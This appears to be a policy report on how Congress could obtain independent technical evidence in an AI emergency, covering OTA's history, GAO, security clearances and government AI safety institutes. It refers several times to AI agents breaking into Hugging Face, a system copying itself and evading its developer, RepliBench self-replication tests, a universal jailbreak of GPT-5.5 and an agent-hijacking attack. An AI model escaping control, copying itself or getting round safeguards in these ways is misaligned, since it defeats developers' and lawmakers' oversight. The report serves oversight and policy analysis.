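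OTA delivered the classified report to Congress at the end of August 1987, about 20 months after Congress ordered it. The Defense Department then had to agree what could go into the public version. According to OTA's preface, the bureaucracy moved very slowly, and at times not at all, until the SDI programme's office stepped in late in November. That office's staff and OTA's revised the whole report together and agreed on a complete text that both considered unclassified. By the end of March 1988 the department had accepted everything except the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system and whether it could survive an attack.

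OTA published the rest of *SDI* in May. For the three missing chapters, it printed the tables of contents and a brief account of the conclusions, without the supporting analysis. In an online copy, each of these chapters is a file of about 6 kilobytes, while the others range from 155 to 902 kilobytes. OTA protested that withholding the chapters kept nothing from adversaries that they did not already know, and that it "stifles rational public debate" in the United States.

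The executive could not change what Congress read in the classified report, but it delayed the public version by about eight months and removed the reasoning on one of the main questions. In an AI crisis, even a one-week delay could have the same effect, because members would have to vote before they could debate the evidence in public or show it to an outside expert.

Publishing the finding did not ensure that people heard it accurately either. In April 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. OTA had written only that the probability of such a failure was large enough to take seriously. The United States never deployed the space-based system, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked.

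Carter's paper was ready for its hearing but easy to attack as one critic's opinion. The 1988 report was harder to dismiss because it had a broad panel and a mandate from Congress, but it took well over two years. A revived office would face the same trade-off in an AI crisis, because the safeguards that make technical advice credible to both parties take time. If the office dropped them to meet a deadline, the losing side would have a reason to ignore its advice.

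### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. The next year they cut OTA's budget to zero, saving about $22 million a year, but they never repealed its statute. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, argued that OTA duplicated the work of CRS and GAO, though he conceded in the same debate that "OTA has done a good job".

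OTA's defenders answered that the other agencies did different work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, said GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists". Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, told colleagues that 58% of OTA's staff held PhDs, compared with 4% of GAO's (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). A proposal to move OTA's work into CRS, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million, did not make it into the final law. The duplication argument looks weak in hindsight, because GAO did not start a technology assessment until 2002.

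The complaint that OTA was slow was better founded. Jon Peha, a former congressional staffer who favours reviving OTA, said this was probably the most frequent criticism from both supporters and detractors. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House science committee, said reports too often arrived well after the decisions. OTA's supporters pointed to its briefings and testimony, and Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said many of the reports were still useful years later. A report that takes 18 months can still matter for a programme like SDI, which Congress funded year after year, but it is of little use for a one-off vote on emergency powers unless OTA happens to have finished it beforehand.

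The Carter paper was the critics' best evidence of bias. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, went much further and said in 1988 that OTA had been "obsessed" with proving SDI wrong. Holt replied that the technology would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so. It is hard to believe that the later report was written simply to oppose SDI, given the mix of people on the 1988 panel and the help SDI's own staff gave in revising the public version. But many Republicans thought OTA's work leaned towards liberal policies, and an agency that needs a new appropriation every year can be shut down because of its reputation.

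At a board meeting in March 1984, before the Carter paper appeared, the Republican senator Ted Stevens worried that by taking on such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, wrote in 1995 that OTA was small and got lost in the rush to cut budgets. Thirty years later he told Duffany that its highly visible work on subjects such as Star Wars was part of the reason it closed. Both explanations can be true, but the second matters more for AI, because the reports that would be most valuable in a crisis, those that contradict a president or a powerful company, are also the most likely to get an office defunded.

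### What Congress has now

GAO now does most of OTA's old work. Its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, including 42 with PhDs, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). The projected team is larger than OTA's permanent staff was. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers called Spotlights. It had also started providing the quick help that OTA's critics wanted. In 2024 it gave committees and members more than 90 technical consultations, and it returned comments on some AI bills within 24 hours.

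| Product | Usual time | What Congress gets |
|---|---|---|
| OTA full assessment | 1 to 2 years | 200 to 300 pages, with an outside panel and the board's approval |
| OTA briefing or testimony | Short notice | What the staff already knew |
| GAO Spotlight | About 3 months | Two pages on a new technology |
| GAO accelerated report | 3 to 9 months | Experts' views, or the results of a commissioned test |
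| GAO consultation | From 24 hours | Comments on a bill, data analysis or help with a hearing |

For one of its accelerated reports, GAO tested private companies' claims by buying 12 prenatal vitamin products and paying an accredited laboratory to analyse them. It found that 11 did not fully match their labels. The project took less than nine months. GAO could test an AI model that is on public sale in a similar way, and probably faster, but it could not buy an unreleased model or the logs of one that had escaped.

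GAO's preparation has sometimes been well timed. It published a two-page Spotlight on AI agents in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Members who had read it would have known what an agent was, but they could not have used a general overview to find out what 700 agents did in July.

GAO's budget is also under threat. In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting it roughly in half, to $415.4 million (Bloomberg Government, *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure*, 2025). The attempt failed (Roll Call, *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama*, 2026). In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a smaller cut of about a quarter, to $611.9 million, Roll Call reported. The committee's Democrats said this would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs (*House Republicans Advance Legislative Branch Funding Bill*,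 2026). Even the $860 million GAO requested would have left it with about 10% fewer staff than in late 2024, its acting head told senators (Brown, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

GAO would cut its quickest services first, because work required by law takes priority over help such as a telephone call about an AI bill. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned in June 2025 that the deeper cut would force the agency to stop all technical assistance and reduce its spending on science and technology.

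GAO is also slightly less independent of the executive than OTA was. The legislators on OTA's board chose its director, whereas the president nominates the head of GAO from candidates a congressional commission suggests, and the Senate confirms the choice. The 15-year term gives the head a good deal of protection, but Dodaro's has ended, so the president now has a say in who succeeds him. GAO has a legal right to see most federal agencies' records but no general right to see a private developer's.

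Members of Congress can turn to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) for a fast, confidential answer, especially about what existing law allows. But CRS may be too cautious in a crisis. It reports a former employee's complaint that its move from nonpartisan advice to neutrality weakened its analysis. A neutral memo sets out what each side says about an escaped AI system, but a member facing a vote needs to know if one side's evidence is poor. CRS also tested AI summaries in 2026. Faster summaries could free analysts for harder questions, but would not give them evidence that CRS lacks.

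### Germany and Britain

Several European parliaments set up technology offices partly on OTA's model and kept them after Congress closed OTA. The German Bundestag's office opened in 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the Bundestag's research committee decides what the office studies. Its larger projects can take as long as OTA's did, but it also writes shorter background papers.

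OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the German office published its study of ChatGPT and similar models within six months. GAO published a two-page Spotlight on generative AI in June 2023 and its full assessments in 2024. The German office was somewhat quicker, with a much longer document. It had people who already followed the field, and a study of how a technology works and what it may do to schools or jobs can rely on published research, without any help from OpenAI.

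Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, works on a smaller scale. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. Parliament also has research libraries that answer individual members' questions, much as CRS does.

Neither country's office investigates incidents or can order a company to hand over records. Their example suggests that a legislature can get a competent study of a new technology in about six months, or a good short briefing sooner. Neither office has had to check a government's account of an AI emergency, so their record doesn't show whether such an office could do it in a week.

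### Three ways to rebuild

The simplest course would be to fund OTA under its old statute. Congress would not need to pass a new law, and the statute already gives the office a right to agency information and its board subpoena power. The House voted $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum. GAO's budget is roughly $270,000 per employee, so $6 million might pay for about 22 people. An office of OTA's old size would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

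A revived OTA could not give advice as soon as it was funded. Before its first study began, congressional leaders would have to appoint the board, the board would have to choose a director, and the director would have to hire staff and find offices. Congress has restarted an agency on a small budget before. It defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies work, in the same year as OTA, and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

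Reviving OTA is harder politically than legally. Some conservatives have favoured it, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that recommended revival in 2018. But a 2019 bill to update OTA had 50 Democratic co-sponsors in the House and one Republican, and a version introduced in the 2023–24 Congress had 11 co-sponsors. Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 should help, although Democrats did not fund OTA when they controlled both in 2021 and 2022.

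Two more recent drafts would avoid OTA's name and history. They come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it on biotechnology and security, but both also cover AI.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science and technology team into law for ten years, with a promise of "complete research independence". Any member, including one in the minority, could ask the team to appraise a technology assessment or recommendation that the president or an agency had sent to Congress. This is close to what a legislature needs in an AI crisis. The team could hire specialists outside the usual civil service rules, which should speed up the recruitment of people who understand advanced AI. It could also give classified briefings, though its staff would need the executive's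 permission to see the material.

The draft authorises $13.4 million a year. At GAO's average cost per employee, that would cover about 50 people, less than a third of the current team, so the money makes sense only as an addition to what GAO already spends. The draft adds no new power to obtain evidence from agencies or companies. The duty to help applies only as far as funding allows, so in a bad budget year a member might wait a long time for an appraisal.

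The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science and technology adviser with a small office. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, recommended something similar in 2019. It thought Congress had plenty of information but lacked people to help members absorb it, a diagnosis that fits the Iraq vote very well.

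Congressional leaders would appoint the first adviser within 90 days of the draft becoming law, choosing from CRS and GAO staff. The adviser could lend experts to committees and hire consultants, so a committee might have a specialist at its side during a briefing. The draft does not say what this would cost. It also has weaknesses as a check on the executive and on developers:

- Agencies would have to give the adviser any information requested "unless the disclosure is prohibited by law". Much of the evidence in an AI crisis is likely to be classified or to contain trade secrets that agencies may not lawfully reveal, so the right could fail when the adviser most needed it.
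- Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by a simple resolution, without the other's agreement. A majority that supported the president could remove someone who doubted the president's account.
- The office would arrange monthly briefings with help from technology industry leaders. These may be informative, but AI companies already have little trouble being heard in Congress.

Building on GAO's team looks like the fastest of the three options, because its people are already working and committees already call them. OTA's board gives the minority party more say and is harder for one side to capture. Congress could get some of both advantages by giving the GAO team a protected budget and a small board balanced between the parties. The board would agree on rules for urgent requests before a crisis. Without such rules, an analyst who told one senator on Wednesday that the president's case was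 weak could face the same accusations Carter did.

### What the office could check by Friday

In the earlier example, a government reports on Monday that an AI system has escaped, and the government wants power over all advanced AI by Friday. Suppose Congress has an office with a few AI specialists, some lawyers, and outside experts already under contract. The office hears the same briefing as the members and has no special access to the developer.

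A revived office could be most useful in checking the claim that the requested power would help. Its staff could read the bill on Monday night and compare it with existing law. By Tuesday they could point out gaps like the Kill Switch bill's exemption for tests. They could also draft a narrower power with an expiry date. GAO already does something close to this when it comments on bills within a day.

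The office could check the reasoning behind an estimate of how bad things could get, but not the estimate itself. Suppose the executive says the system could shut down the power grid. A specialist could ask whether anyone has seen the system carry out such an attack, what defences it would face, and which assumption affects the estimate most. The 1988 software finding came from similar reasoning about what people could and could not test. That finding took OTA many months, but an analyst who had already studied AI and power grids might produce a useful page in two or three days. Testing the system itself would require the developer's cooperation or an AI safety institute's help, and the old statute would not let OTA do it in its own laboratory.

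The office could determine much less about what happened, whether it was continuing, and what caused it. With only a briefing to go on, its staff could spot contradictions, compare the account with public evidence, and tell members which records to ask for. They might find useful public evidence, as researchers did in the Hugging Face case. They could not establish that the system had copied itself, that the copy was still running, or that it had knowingly evaded its developer. If the logs arrived on Tuesday, a few specialists could perhaps confirm the basic sequence of events by Friday, but finding the cause would probably take weeks.

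An encryption warning would be easier to check in one respect, because an outside cryptographer could set the companies a short-key test within days if they cooperated. The office would contribute a list of suitable cryptographers, with contracts and security checks completed in advance. OTA's staff usually assembled its panels after a study began, which would be too late in a five-day crisis.

In most cases, then, the office would advise on Friday that a claim lacked support, not that it was false. That would still be very useful to a member deciding whether to grant a broad permanent power or a narrow temporary one. In 1964 an adviser with only the public account could have asked how sailors had identified an attack at night in bad weather, and whether their commander had any doubts. But to find the intercepts that the NSA left out of its reports, Congress would have needed someone with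 a clearance and permission to read them.

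## Can technical staff with security clearances see the evidence?

Several hundred congressional staff hold security clearances, so in principle Congress employs people who could read something like the missing intercepts of 1964. But a clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets, and the agency that holds the secrets usually decides whether to share them. Few cleared staff are likely to know much about machine learning, and Congress could not get new staff cleared within a week.

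### Who may read what

US agencies classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its release could do. They add a further control, called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), to the most sensitive intelligence, such as anything that might reveal a source or an interception method. An NSA analysis of who was trying to steal an escaped AI model would probably be Top Secret with SCI controls.

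Members of Congress do not need clearances, because the executive presumes that elected officials are trustworthy. But everyone who reads a secret must also have a "need to know", meaning somebody has decided they need that information for their work. Members can argue that their office settles the matter, but the executive has replied that it has the final say, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS)'s *Congressional Oversight Manual*. The presidential order on classification does not mention disclosure to Congress, and no other law restricts Congress's access to classified material. CRS therefore thinks classification alone is probably not a legal ground for refusing a committee, but even if a committee won that argument in court, the ruling would not come within days.

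Staff need a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Their employer in Congress asks for the clearance, and an executive agency investigates them and decides. Who then judges their need to know is disputed. Under Congress's rules it is the congressional office, while the executive insists that it is the agency where the information originated, as POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* explains. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

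| Who wants to read it | How they qualify | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | Election and a need to know | The executive, or the committee that holds the papers |
| A representative's own aide | Clearance up to Top Secret, for at most two aides, without SCI | The executive |
| A senator's own aide | Clearance for two aides, or three on some committees; one may hold SCI | The executive |
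| Committee staff | Clearance, including SCI, at the chair's request | The chair or the executive |
| Eight congressional leaders | Their posts | The executive, which also decides when to tell only them |
| GAO analysts | Clearance and the agency's cooperation | Intelligence agencies |

Committees add their own rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), the chair of the House Intelligence Committee, after consulting the senior minority member, can give a representative from outside the committee all of a document, part of it, a briefing on it or nothing. The committee also decides whether that representative may bring a cleared aide or take notes. By contrast, the House Armed Services Committee's rules give access to any member with a need to know. How much a member learns about an AI crisis could therefore depend on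 which committee the executive chose to inform.

Suppose a representative on the House science committee asks to read the NSA's analysis of the escaped system. The Intelligence Committee's chair agrees but forbids notes. The representative's AI adviser has a Top Secret clearance but has to wait outside, because the analysis is sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which requires separate approval. Afterwards the representative may not describe the analysis to the adviser. The chair has granted the request, but nobody who could judge the analysis on the representative's behalf has read it.

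### Briefings for leaders only

The executive can also limit what it shares to a much smaller group. When a covert operation is especially sensitive, the law lets the president inform only the "Gang of Eight": the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. For other sensitive intelligence, the executive sometimes tells only the four intelligence committee leaders, a practice based on custom. In an AI crisis, the executive would probably brief those four rather than the Gang of Eight, unless the government planned a covert operation against an escaped system.

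Leaders usually attend these briefings without staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand after a briefing on secret NSA surveillance. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter but could do little else, and the executive could still say that it had informed Congress.

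A leader who heard about the encryption warning in this way would also have had no cryptographer to ask. Letting one technologist attend with the eight leaders would remedy this and raise the number who knew the secret only from eight to nine.

Congressional leaders can also limit access. In November 2026, House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of a briefing by Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026). Democratic sources told the reporters that Democrats had no part in the decision.

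### How many specialists, and how soon?

In April 2019 the Senate had 637 staff with active clearances, 284 of whom were cleared for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). By comparison, about 1.19 million people in the executive branch with access to classified information had Top Secret clearances in 2017. Nearly all the Senate's SCI-cleared staff worked for committees, so only 37 of the 100 senators had an aide who could read SCI. Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push* reports that senators pressed for a change after the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Since late 2021 every senator has been able to nominate one personal aide for SCI clearance, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021). The House still does not allow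 this, and it had published no count of its cleared staff when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) looked in 2020.

There is no public count of cleared staff who understand machine learning or computer security. If 2% of the Senate's 284 cleared staff held PhDs, the same share as among congressional staff generally, about six people would have one in any subject. This is a rough guide, because the intelligence committees may recruit better-qualified people and staff can read a log without a PhD. But Samuel Hammond, whose think tank trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer in 2026 that there was "a dearth of technical talent overall".

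Congress could not fix this after a crisis had begun. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives times for the "high risk" tier of federal background checks, the nearest published match for a Top Secret clearance. Excluding the slowest tenth of cases, the whole process took about 148 days early in 2026. At that pace, a specialist hired by Congress on the day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face would still have been waiting for clearance in early December.

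Executive agencies can let a recruit start work after a preliminary check, which took about 24 days. But House staff are not eligible for interim clearances, and POGO found none in the Senate either. The waiting times are uncertain, because GAO has warned about the quality of the government's data and nobody publishes separate figures for Congress. Even a check that took half as long would be far too slow for a vote in five days, so the only useful specialists would be those who already have clearances.

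### When the executive refuses

The strongest evidence that cleared staff can contradict an agency comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of how the CIA interrogated terrorism suspects after 2001. A small team read more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate accounts of how well its harshest methods worked. The CIA disputed parts of the study, but both sides had read the documents they were arguing about.

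The CIA still controlled much of the process. It made the team work in a building it had leased, and its contractors screened documents before the staff saw them. In 2010 about 900 documents disappeared from the staff's computers. Four years later the CIA's inspector general confirmed that officers had improperly searched the part of the network set aside for the committee. The study ran from March 2009 to December 2012. In an AI crisis, a team with a few days would have to request a much narrower set of evidence, such as the records behind the claim that a system had copied itself.

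The executive has since become more reluctant to share information. In June 2025, a leaked early intelligence assessment cast doubt on President Trump's claim that he had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. After the leak, the administration reportedly planned to limit the classified information it gave to Congress. Representative Chrissy Houlahan (2025), a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence to protest. That October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to clear their contacts with Congress through a central office. The order probably also affects NSA experts, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

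A sweeping leak investigation may make officials even warier of talking to committee staff. In September 2026 the Democratic congressman Jason Crow said that neither he nor his colleagues had received any information about the investigation, according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation* (2026). He called it part of an "effort to create fear". His complaint is partisan, but Congress has often relied on officials who talk to committee staff informally, as a worried centrifuge expert could have done in 2002.

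Cleared specialists could work at GAO, which already has a science team. But the law does not let GAO compel agencies to disclose intelligence, and the CIA has generally refused to cooperate with its auditors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*. A 2011 directive required intelligence agencies to help GAO as far as possible, but excluded information on sources, methods and covert action, and generally excluded reviews of "core" work such as collecting and analysing intelligence. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, feared that agencies would interpret "core" broadly, as the Federation's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* reported at the time.

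GAO's record since then suggests that the exclusion has mattered. Between July 2011 and September 2025, GAO made 122 recommendations to the Director of National Intelligence, which GAO (2025) groups under management, facilities, workforce and vetting. None of these categories covers whether an intelligence judgement was correct.

Civilian agencies have also become harder to audit. *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (NOTUS, 2026) reports that GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had run into "significant access issues" over the previous year and a half. They named the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, among the least cooperative. Some agencies argued that GAO had no authority to act on a request from a committee's senior minority member. In a study of the federal consumer finance agency, analysts had to search court filings and press releases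 for answers. GAO's general counsel said that it was still getting what it needed for most of its work, and the Biden administration's Education Department had caused delays too. Most GAO projects can absorb a delay of some weeks, but a check on an emergency request would then come too late.

### Britain's committee and its staff

Britain concentrates access in the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both Houses of Parliament and routinely read highly classified material. Their access has improved legislation. While Parliament debated a surveillance bill in 2023 and 2024, the committee questioned the agencies in private and proposed amendments. Partly as a result, only five named ministers may stand in for the Prime Minister in approving the interception of a legislator's messages. An AI emergency bill would need to be narrowed in the same way, but in days instead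 of months.

But the committee's staff work inside the Cabinet Office, a central government department, and the committee oversees substantial parts of that department. In 2013 the government agreed to move the committee's office out of the department and to protect its staff from interference until the move. In the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee* (2025), its chairman, Lord Beamish, wrote that those protections had been "comprehensively dismantled" and described an "oversight crisis".

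The Cabinet Office also controlled the budget for the office of the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament. The committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) records that the Cabinet Office cut the committee's office from 15.1 full-time posts to 9, and its budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million. Meanwhile, the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. A minister approved 15 extra posts shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act on the decision. The committee said that at times it could not perform its legal duties.

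Relations have since improved. The Prime Minister met the committee in July 2025, the first such meeting in over ten years, and by December the committee was recruiting. In April 2026 a minister confirmed the extra money but said officials were still looking for the "best operating model", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The committee therefore had more staff but was not yet independent of the Cabinet Office. Its December press notice still gave a Cabinet Office email address for the press officer.

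The committee cannot count on seeing everything, either. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Statement in relation to Detention and Rendition* (2019) records that in 2017 the government refused to let the committee question officers who had been involved in the detention of terrorism suspects. The committee published what it had found up to that point. It also ceases to exist when Parliament is dissolved for an election. Parliament was dissolved on 30 May 2024, and the new committee did not exist until 16 December, a gap of 200 days. If an AI crisis had come that autumn, Parliament would have had no members able to examine the secret evidence on its behalf.

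The committee can also miss newer bodies, because its remit depends on a list that the government has not kept up to date. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 inside a civilian department, appears to be one of them. Ordinary parliamentary committees are poorly equipped to examine any secret work it does.

### Getting specialists into the room

Congress could employ a standing pool of cleared technologists and let both parties use them. At GAO's average cost per employee, a pool of 20 would cost about $5.4 million a year. The clearances would add little to that, because the agency that grants a clearance pays for it. The Tech CONNECT draft does not provide for clearing the experts it would lend to committees.

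The House's current rules would hinder a pool. A committee must employ the staff it sponsors for clearance, and its chair must make the request. If a committee and a member share an aide, the rules count the aide as personal staff, who cannot hold SCI. The House would need to let the pool's director request clearances. Both chambers could also give the senior minority member of a committee the same right as the chair to bring a specialist to a briefing. Otherwise, a chair who supported the president could keep the specialists out.

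Congress can change these rules without the president's help, but it cannot make the executive grant a staff member a clearance or accept that they have a need to know. The executive can also revoke clearances, as the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, did to 37 current and former officials in August 2025. A specialist who had embarrassed the administration might reasonably worry about losing their clearance too. Spreading the work among several people would help a little, since the check could continue if one of them were removed.

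Congress has the most leverage when the executive needs its vote. Members could refuse to grant an emergency power until two of their own technologists had read the evidence for it. The executive might still say no, but it would have to explain why Congress should make the decision without seeing the evidence. This would have worked better before the Iraq vote than during the encryption warning, because in the latter case the administration was asking companies to pause their research and needed nothing from Congress.

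Congress could also arrange clearances in advance for outside experts. The Senate already allows consultants and fellows to see classified material on the same terms as staff. Some cryptographers and computer scientists have clearances from earlier government work, which should shorten the wait. The executive branch has consulted independent scientists since 1960, when it began using JASON, a group made up mostly of academics with clearances. Congress would have to pay its own experts to avoid the risk of depending on the executive branch for money. The Defense Department ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because another agency took over.

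Many of the people who best understand advanced AI are employed by its developers, own shares in them or hope to work for them. Congress could require experts to declare such interests before a crisis and keep them off cases that involve their own company. These rules would shrink the list of eligible experts considerably, which is another reason to prepare it early.

Technical fellowships are the quickest source of ordinary expertise. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Critics object that these programmes often have links to the technology industry. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

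Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. Without them, some offices would have only the companies' own briefings. He also asked why Congress relies on private money "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". A fellow with a distant link to industry is probably much better than nobody for drafting a bill on chatbots. But a fellow whose salary comes partly from OpenAI should not be the one to check OpenAI's account of an escaped system, however honest the fellow is.

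A fellowship often lasts about a year, and the background check could take up nearly five months of it. When the fellow leaves, Congress has to start again with someone new. Fellowships therefore make most sense as a way to recruit for a permanent pool of cleared specialists.

### Developers' logs are a different kind of secret

A clearance would have been little help with most of the evidence in the Hugging Face case. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and the agents' transcripts belonged to OpenAI. Even the highest clearance gives a specialist no right to read them, and OpenAI may show them to people who have none. If the company sends copies to the NSA, the agency may classify what it learns from them, and a congressional specialist may then need the agency's permission too. A committee would do better to ask the company directly and early.

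Companies' frequent objection that logs contain trade secrets is a weaker defence against Congress than it sounds. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal confidential business information without legal authority, and people have often cited it to justify keeping documents from committees. The Congressional Research Service found nothing in the law's history to suggest that it was meant to apply to Congress. Courts have also held that giving a document to Congress is not the same as publishing it. If a company is willing to help but fears breaking a confidentiality law, a committee can issue a "friendly subpoena" to give it legal cover.

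An unwilling company could argue more convincingly that Congress might not keep its logs secret. The Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in the chamber, so the company could do little if a member read its logs aloud there. Congress could address most of this concern by having its technologists read the logs on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement and report their conclusions to members without the sensitive details. Congress and the company would need to negotiate that agreement before a crisis. It should let the technologists choose which logs to read, because otherwise they would see only what the company had selected.

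## Can legislators rely on briefings from government AI safety institutes?

A legislature's own technologists would have to negotiate access with a developer before they could examine its AI model. Government AI safety institutes already test unreleased models under standing agreements, and their staff know what to look for. In an AI crisis, an institute that had already tested a model could probably brief lawmakers within a day or two on what the model can do.

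A briefing from a government AI safety institute is a fairly good way to check a developer's claims but a poor way to check the government's, because the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are both part of the executive. The problem was worse in the United States by late 2026, because CAISI had stopped publishing its findings and the NSA was testing new models largely in secret.

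### What the institutes do

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to that department's minister. No act of Parliament created it or gives it any right of access. Developers let it test their models before release voluntarily.

The institute tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether the model's safeguards hold, and whether the model could escape human control. To test for escape, it uses RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in April 2025 that cover the steps an AI agent would need to copy itself. The best models at the time could rent computers from a cloud company and copy files out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled to pass identity checks or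 keep a copy running for long.

A legislature would want this kind of test if a government announced that a model had copied itself onto rented computers. The institute could run the existing tasks on the model and report within days whether it had the necessary skills. Only logs could establish whether the model had used them.

CAISI began in the same month as the British institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has voluntary agreements with AI companies to test their models for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) records that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*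 (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for making the results public.

How long a test takes depends mostly on whether the testers have done something similar before. Running an existing set of tasks on a new model may take days, while designing a test for a new danger can take months. An institute's speed in a crisis therefore depends on whether it has prepared for a similar one, as was also true of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

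### Tests that corrected developers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. A company may gain from a claim like that, so an outside check was useful. The British institute had the model try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the task in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it.

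The institute also noted that its test network had no defenders and lacked the security tools that many real companies use, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Lawmakers could use both the test result, which supported the developer's claim, and this caveat, which limited how far they should extend it.

Later that month the institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a whole class of requests it is supposed to refuse. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but it gave the institute a misconfigured version, so the testers could not confirm that the final fix worked. A member of Parliament who heard only that OpenAI had fixed the problem would not have known that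 the fix was unconfirmed.

CAISI has also corrected a developer. In 2025 it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. But CAISI combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

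In all these cases the institute was checking a company. Published tests in which either institute contradicted its own government are much harder to find. CAISI's best-known report, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may well be right, but because they suited the administration, they are weak evidence that CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed it.

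### Who decides in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary review of powerful models before release. It was to work like this:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The threshold comes from a classified test of hacking ability.
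2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention CAISI, and it lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as a body to consult. It also does not require anyone to tell Congress the test results. The classified test covers only hacking, so even a member who was allowed to see the results might learn nothing about whether a model would evade its developer or help with a biological weapon.

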